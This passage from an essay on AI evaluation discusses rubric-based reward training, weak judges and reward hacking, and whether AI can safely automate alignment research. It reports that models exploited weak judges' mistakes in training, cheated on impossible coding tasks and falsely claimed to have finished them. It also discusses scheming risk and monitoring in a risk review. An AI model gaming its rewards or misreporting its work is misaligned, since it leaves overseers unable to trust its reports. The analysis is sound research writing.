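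The alignment student with the colonisation essay considered letting the model polish it as a class exercise, then decided that people would use that excuse as a workaround. The student with the question about sin added a rule that a model should never write as if it had beliefs of its own. Three of the five alignment students became more confident and two became less confident. One of those two said, "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident." An evaluation that treated confidence as success would count this against the system, although the student may have had good reason to doubt the first answer.

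Some students found the multiverse overwhelming. One philosophy student worried about losing sight of the original question, but thought the system had helped in the end. A poetry student asked why anyone would write a poem about an idea that wasn't theirs. Another wanted to exclude second-person poems, which is easy in ChatGPT but impossible in the multiverse, which takes no instructions after the theme.

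The biggest problem with the study is that every participant used the multiverse second. People often improve an essay when they return to it, so they might have made some of the same revisions after another 20 minutes with ChatGPT. A comparison group that spent the second session with ChatGPT would show how much the multiverse added. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of generating the tree, checking it and displaying it.

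The poetry results are weak evidence that showing the decisions behind the poems helps, because the students mostly valued having many complete, specific poems to compare and said less about the decisions. A varied collection of poems without the tree might have helped them as much. The philosophy students talked more about how the answers were related, so their results are stronger evidence for showing the reasons that separate answers.

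### Choosing the form of an answer

A model can give people some of this benefit without a tree of 60 decisions. It could answer the question about death in one sentence: "It makes sense to fear death if death is bad because of the good life it takes away, but not if only what we experience can harm us." This reply is shorter than most lists of philosophers' views, and it shows the reader which claim to think about next. The model can add other approaches if the reader wants them.

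The model can answer the patient with a dull stomach ache in the same way. It can say that waiting a day is reasonable if the pain stays mild, that certain signs mean the patient should get help at once, and that seeing a doctor today makes sense if the worry bothers the patient more than the cost of the visit. If the symptoms suggest an emergency, the model should give one instruction and leave the rest for later.

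Many questions don't need several answers and the reasons that separate them. Someone who asks how many divisors 196 has wants one answer. Someone who asks for a poem about time probably wants one poem and, if they don't like it, a second that is really different. A moderator who asks whether "I hate boomers" breaks a site's rules needs a verdict and the rule behind it. A student who asks whether it is hate speech would learn more from an explanation of how the answer depends on whether a generation can be a target of it.

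An evaluator can test whether a model's stated reasons affect its answer by changing one fact about the user at a time. A reply that depends on death being the end should change if the user says they believe in an afterlife, but not if they only mention their name. If the name changes the answer, the model is either varying its answer at random or fitting it to what the user might want to hear, even if it lists many perspectives.

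## Tasks that people judge badly and the effects of training on judged scores

Evaluators usually test an automated judge by comparing it with people. This works only if people can recognise a good answer, and on some tasks they can't. The problem gets worse when developers use judged scores to train a model, because the model then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

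*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, following a 2024 post by Jan Leike in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about how well they were done.

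A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though it is hard to say exactly what makes the answer correct. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI worry more about fuzzy tasks they call hard to supervise, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding more judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

People can judge a question badly even when it has a true answer. According to Bowkis and colleagues, most nineteenth-century physicists accepted without supporting evidence that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. A panel of leading physicists would have agreed with each other and been wrong. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 later changed physicists' minds.

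According to *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because it's hard to check whether a clear goal has been met. For example, someone who asks for a poem about time may not know what they want. A patient with a stomach ache wants to get better, but nobody can tell today whether advice to wait it out was good. The doctor may know in a week. Later outcomes also help in judging forecasts and business plans, but they don't settle questions such as whether we should fear death.

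Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by the way people check it:

| Kind of research | Typical question for the evaluator | How well people judge it, in Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Did this precise measure improve? | Best of the three |
| Normal science | Does the hypothesis fit the data? Is the maths correct? | Fairly well |
| Conceptual research | Is this argument right, when no experiment or proof can settle it? | Much less well |

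Carlsmith counts biology, physics and mathematics as normal science, and philosophy and futurism as conceptual research. Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, includes a lot of normal science and some conceptual research. Carlsmith would automate the normal science first and use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual research.

### Rubrics as rewards

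If nobody can check a task, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes, a model's ability at it has to come from generalisation or from weaker means such as imitation. Developers have also tried a third option, which is to let a judge stand in for the check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this as follows:

1. A strong language model reads a prompt and a reference answer, and writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
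2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. An LLM judge decides which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.
4. The training algorithm uses these rewards in the same way as verifiable ones.

If a rubric has only one criterion, "matches the answer key", this is the same as training on a checkable task.

One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours, because his blood has become dangerously acidic. A formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of quantity). Correcting the acidity too quickly can cause complications, so the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq. With the weights from the experiments, a slightly shortened version of the rubric looks like this:

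| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the patient gets only part of the total at first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows how to calculate 780 mEq, then gives the lower dose | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains what the patient's base deficit means | Optional | 0.3 |
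| Mentions the risk of correcting the acidity too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 |

A reply consisting only of "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours" meets one criterion and gets a reward of 1.0 / 5.3, or 0.19. A reply that applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 mEq gets 1.7 / 5.3, or 0.32. A full and correct reply would score higher than both, but if the model's attempts included only these two, training would favour the dangerous 780 mEq reply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because an answer that fails a critical criterion can recover the lost points by meeting easier ones.

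Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, perhaps because the judge could treat a dangerous dose as worse than its weight in the rubric implied. A small model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric.

In a further test, they trained on some of HealthBench's prompts and evaluated the models on 1,000 others:

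| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a good answer to compare with accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. That is encouraging, but it can only help with tasks where somebody can write a good answer.

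### The choice of judge

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, using the same rubrics each time. The model scored 25.7% on HealthBench before training and between 29.6% and 33.9% afterward, so the gain ranged from 3.9 to 8.2 percentage points depending on the judge.

Averaging two judges' ratings gave a score of 30.7%, between the results for each judge alone. The score rose to 34.7% when the researchers gave the average reward to the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, so that training neither strengthened nor weakened those answers. Their best version used a different pair of judges, also gave more weight to the more confident judge, and reached 36.4%.

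I am cautious about the exact size of these gains. In a test on 1,000 prompts, ignoring 5% of the answers raised the score from 31.4% to 33.0%, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 27.3%. There's no obvious reason why ignoring slightly fewer answers should lower the score so much, so luck in individual training runs may explain part of the difference. The researchers report repeated training runs only for GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

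Ignoring disagreement also has a drawback that perspectivists would recognise. Liu and colleagues warn that the ignored answers may include some where one judge correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed.

Training with some judges made answers much longer. With one judge, 97% of the trained model's answers reached the 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before training. With another, a length penalty cut the average answer length from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score went up slightly.

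### How models exploit a rubric

A judge's small mistakes matter more in training than in evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that mistakes only make the scores noisier when a judge grades a fixed set of answers, but during training the model can earn rewards by exploiting any consistent mistake.

The most thorough study of this is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They trained a small model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

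| Training judge | Newly credited criteria rejected in medicine | In science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Most of the model's apparent improvement late in training with the weak judge was therefore false credit. Its reward kept rising, but its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

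In about a third of the false credits, a criterion had two parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. In the bicarbonate rubric, for example, a careless judge might give the dangerous reply credit for calculating 780 mEq even though it never mentions the lower dose, which would raise its reward from 0.32 to 0.45.

A stronger judge fixes many of these mistakes, but it can't fix a bad rubric. When the three panel models used the rubric to compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

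The rubrics had put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 8.6% on being correct or leaving things out. This is understandable because listing the facts a good answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. Gunjal and colleagues also found that removing the pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference to the trained model's score, and they suggest that a model can't easily predict which mistakes to warn against.

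Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more penalties would solve the problem, so the link between the weights and the worse answers is only a correlation. They also trained each version only once.

The researchers found a way to tell when to stop training that takes little computation. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the panel's scores improved. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores peaked, although the training reward was still rising.

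### Attempts to make rubrics harder to exploit

Yu and colleagues decide for each criterion, rather than for the whole task, whether a program can check it. For a criterion such as "recommends about 150 mEq", a model would extract the dose from the answer without seeing the correct dose, and a program would compare the two. Only criteria that no program can check go to a judge. If an answer fails an essential criterion, its reward is zero.

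They tested this on questions about images, where it beat training on checkable answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points across 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Someone still has to decide which criteria are essential. Under the rule about essential criteria, the dangerous bicarbonate reply would score zero, but so would the short reply with the correct dose, because the rubric calls the formula essential too.

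Other researchers change the training process or repair the rubric beforehand. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to learn the quirks of a particular rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks rubrics for faults before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge a known bias to see when a model starts to exploit it. This method is useful for testing a repair, but only against biases that somebody has thought of.

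### Whether experts would see the gains

HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, but in the medical experiments by Gunjal, Liu, Mahmoud and their colleagues, language models did the final grading against those criteria. So the experiments don't show whether doctors would prefer the trained models' advice.

Some of the gains also appear on tests with answer keys. Gunjal and colleagues' best method beat training on plain ratings by up to 7%, in relative terms, on GPQA Diamond. The gains are much weaker when judges assess whole answers without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but they did not report a similar check of its overall preferences. Doctors might give more weight to completeness than the panel did, and less to length.

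A blind comparison, with doctors reading answers from before and after training, would be a much better test. It would show whether the medical advice got worse or just longer. The models in these studies were small and the judges are no longer the best available, so the results may differ for today's leading models.

### When approval does not show that an answer is right

Doctors could at least judge the bicarbonate answers. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with work that experts also judge badly. A popular plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI agents do more and more of the alignment research. Each generation would help show that the next one is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could fail disastrously even if no agent tries to sabotage it:

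1. The research has to produce an overall estimate of how likely it is that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal.
2. Nobody can safely find out by letting the model loose where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results say about the model's behaviour elsewhere.
3. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements, and in combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions.
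4. Agents that train on human approval will learn to produce work that people approve of, whether or not it is right.
5. In physics, later experiments usually expose mistakes. Here, a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Shared assumptions can make a group of papers much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model is scheming at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. Treating them as independent would then make the overall estimate far too low, even if every paper were correct about its own result.

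Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI than with people. Copies of the same model tend to share blind spots, and they can write more papers than anyone can review carefully. They also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

Training on reviewers' approval also changes which mistakes remain. If reviewers notice nine in ten coding errors but only one in ten bad assumptions, training will discourage coding errors much more strongly. The work will keep looking better, but most of its remaining mistakes will be the kind reviewers miss.

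There is some evidence that models make their work look better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder and larger tasks. Researchers caught all of these cases, so the cases show that models can produce misleading work but not that experts regularly miss it, which is much harder to test.

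### Leike's more hopeful view

Leike, who does alignment research at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike argues that people only need a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. They don't need to align a superintelligence directly. Human researchers could read and understand the model's work, since it would be at a human level.

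Leike also thinks much of this research is already measurable or could become measurable. Researchers could write a rubric, train a model on it, see how the model exploits it and write a better one. Models could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. Leike adds that researchers currently spend only a small part of their time on decisions that require research taste.

Repeating an experiment catches flukes, but if every repetition uses the same flawed method, the results will all agree. Rewriting a rubric works if somebody notices what is wrong with the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues noticed because their judges could compare whole answers without the rubric. People and models may both miss such problems on tasks they judge badly.

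Performance gap recovered, one of the measures Leike mentions, has a similar limit. Suppose a weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and a strong model could get 80% with perfect training. If the strong model gets 75% after learning from the weak supervisor, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Researchers need the right answers to calculate this, so they can use the measure only on tasks that somebody can already mark.

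Leike acknowledges the main weakness in the argument in the post, which is that Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without making much progress. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their methods have little to improve.

In the comments, a critic argued that science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, and that research by copies of one model would lose this protection. The critic added that research involves too many fuzzy decisions for anyone to check them all, including choices about what to plot. Leike agreed that shared mistakes are a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time and to adjust the models' instructions when they find a problem. Leike also thought most small fuzzy decisions don't matter much, and that developers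 can collect training data from human researchers instead of relying on models to generalise far beyond their training.

These replies work well for mistakes that people can recognise once they look, but they don't address Bowkis and colleagues' worry about mistakes that careful reviewers would also make. A model trained on data from human researchers would learn their blind spots along with their good judgement.

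### A risk report as a fuzzy task

Developers already have to make judgements of this kind. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

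There is also no answer key for either verdict. A year without a catastrophe would be some evidence that the risk was low, but a model with a 5% chance of causing one that year would usually not cause one either.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Some people expect models that train on a widening range of checkable tasks to get better at uncheckable ones too. The fact that models already write well may not be evidence of this, because Bowkis and colleagues argue that writing is a fuzzy task people judge easily, so developers could train models on it directly with human feedback. But how easily people can judge writing depends on the reader. The lay readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had no consistent preference between prose that experts found very different in quality.

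Other evidence is limited. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models from a three-year period the same hard-to-check research task and found steady partial progress. But this is only one task, and many changes in how developers train models could have caused the progress. *Benchmarking Real Work* notes that models seem to do worse on tasks that people grade by hand, but calls this anecdotal. Gunjal and colleagues' gains on GPQA Diamond show transfer in the opposite direction, from judged answers to checkable ones.

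A good experiment needs tasks that seem uncheckable to the model's supervisors but have answers that someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources. Researchers could use tasks that experts judge well and non-experts judge badly, with the non-experts as supervisors. Or they could use completed research whose results are too recent to be in the model's training data.

They could then train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks and another on the non-experts' approval. Before looking at the results, they would predict how much each copy would improve on the hidden tasks. Experts would mark the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and the non-experts would say which they approved of.

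| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The copy trained on checkable tasks gives more correct answers, by about the predicted amount | Generalisation works well enough to rely on for similar tasks |
| It improves in some fields but not others, and nobody predicted which | Ability transfers, but developers can't count on it |
| It doesn't improve on the hidden tasks | Developers need a better way to judge fuzzy work directly |
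| The copy trained on approval wins more approval but gives no more correct answers | Approval is misleading, as Bowkis and colleagues argue |

The prediction matters because nobody will be able to grade the answers to a real alignment problem afterwards, so developers will have to know in advance whether the training should have worked. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment in several fields and with increasingly capable models, since a single success could be luck.

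A clear failure would be easier to interpret than a success. If training on checkable tasks didn't help with research that experts can judge, there would be little reason to trust it on research that nobody can judge. If it did help, Leike's plan would look much better for models at about the human level. But Bowkis and colleagues could still argue that the hardest alignment problems differ from any task with a known answer, and an experiment that needs known answers can't rule that out.
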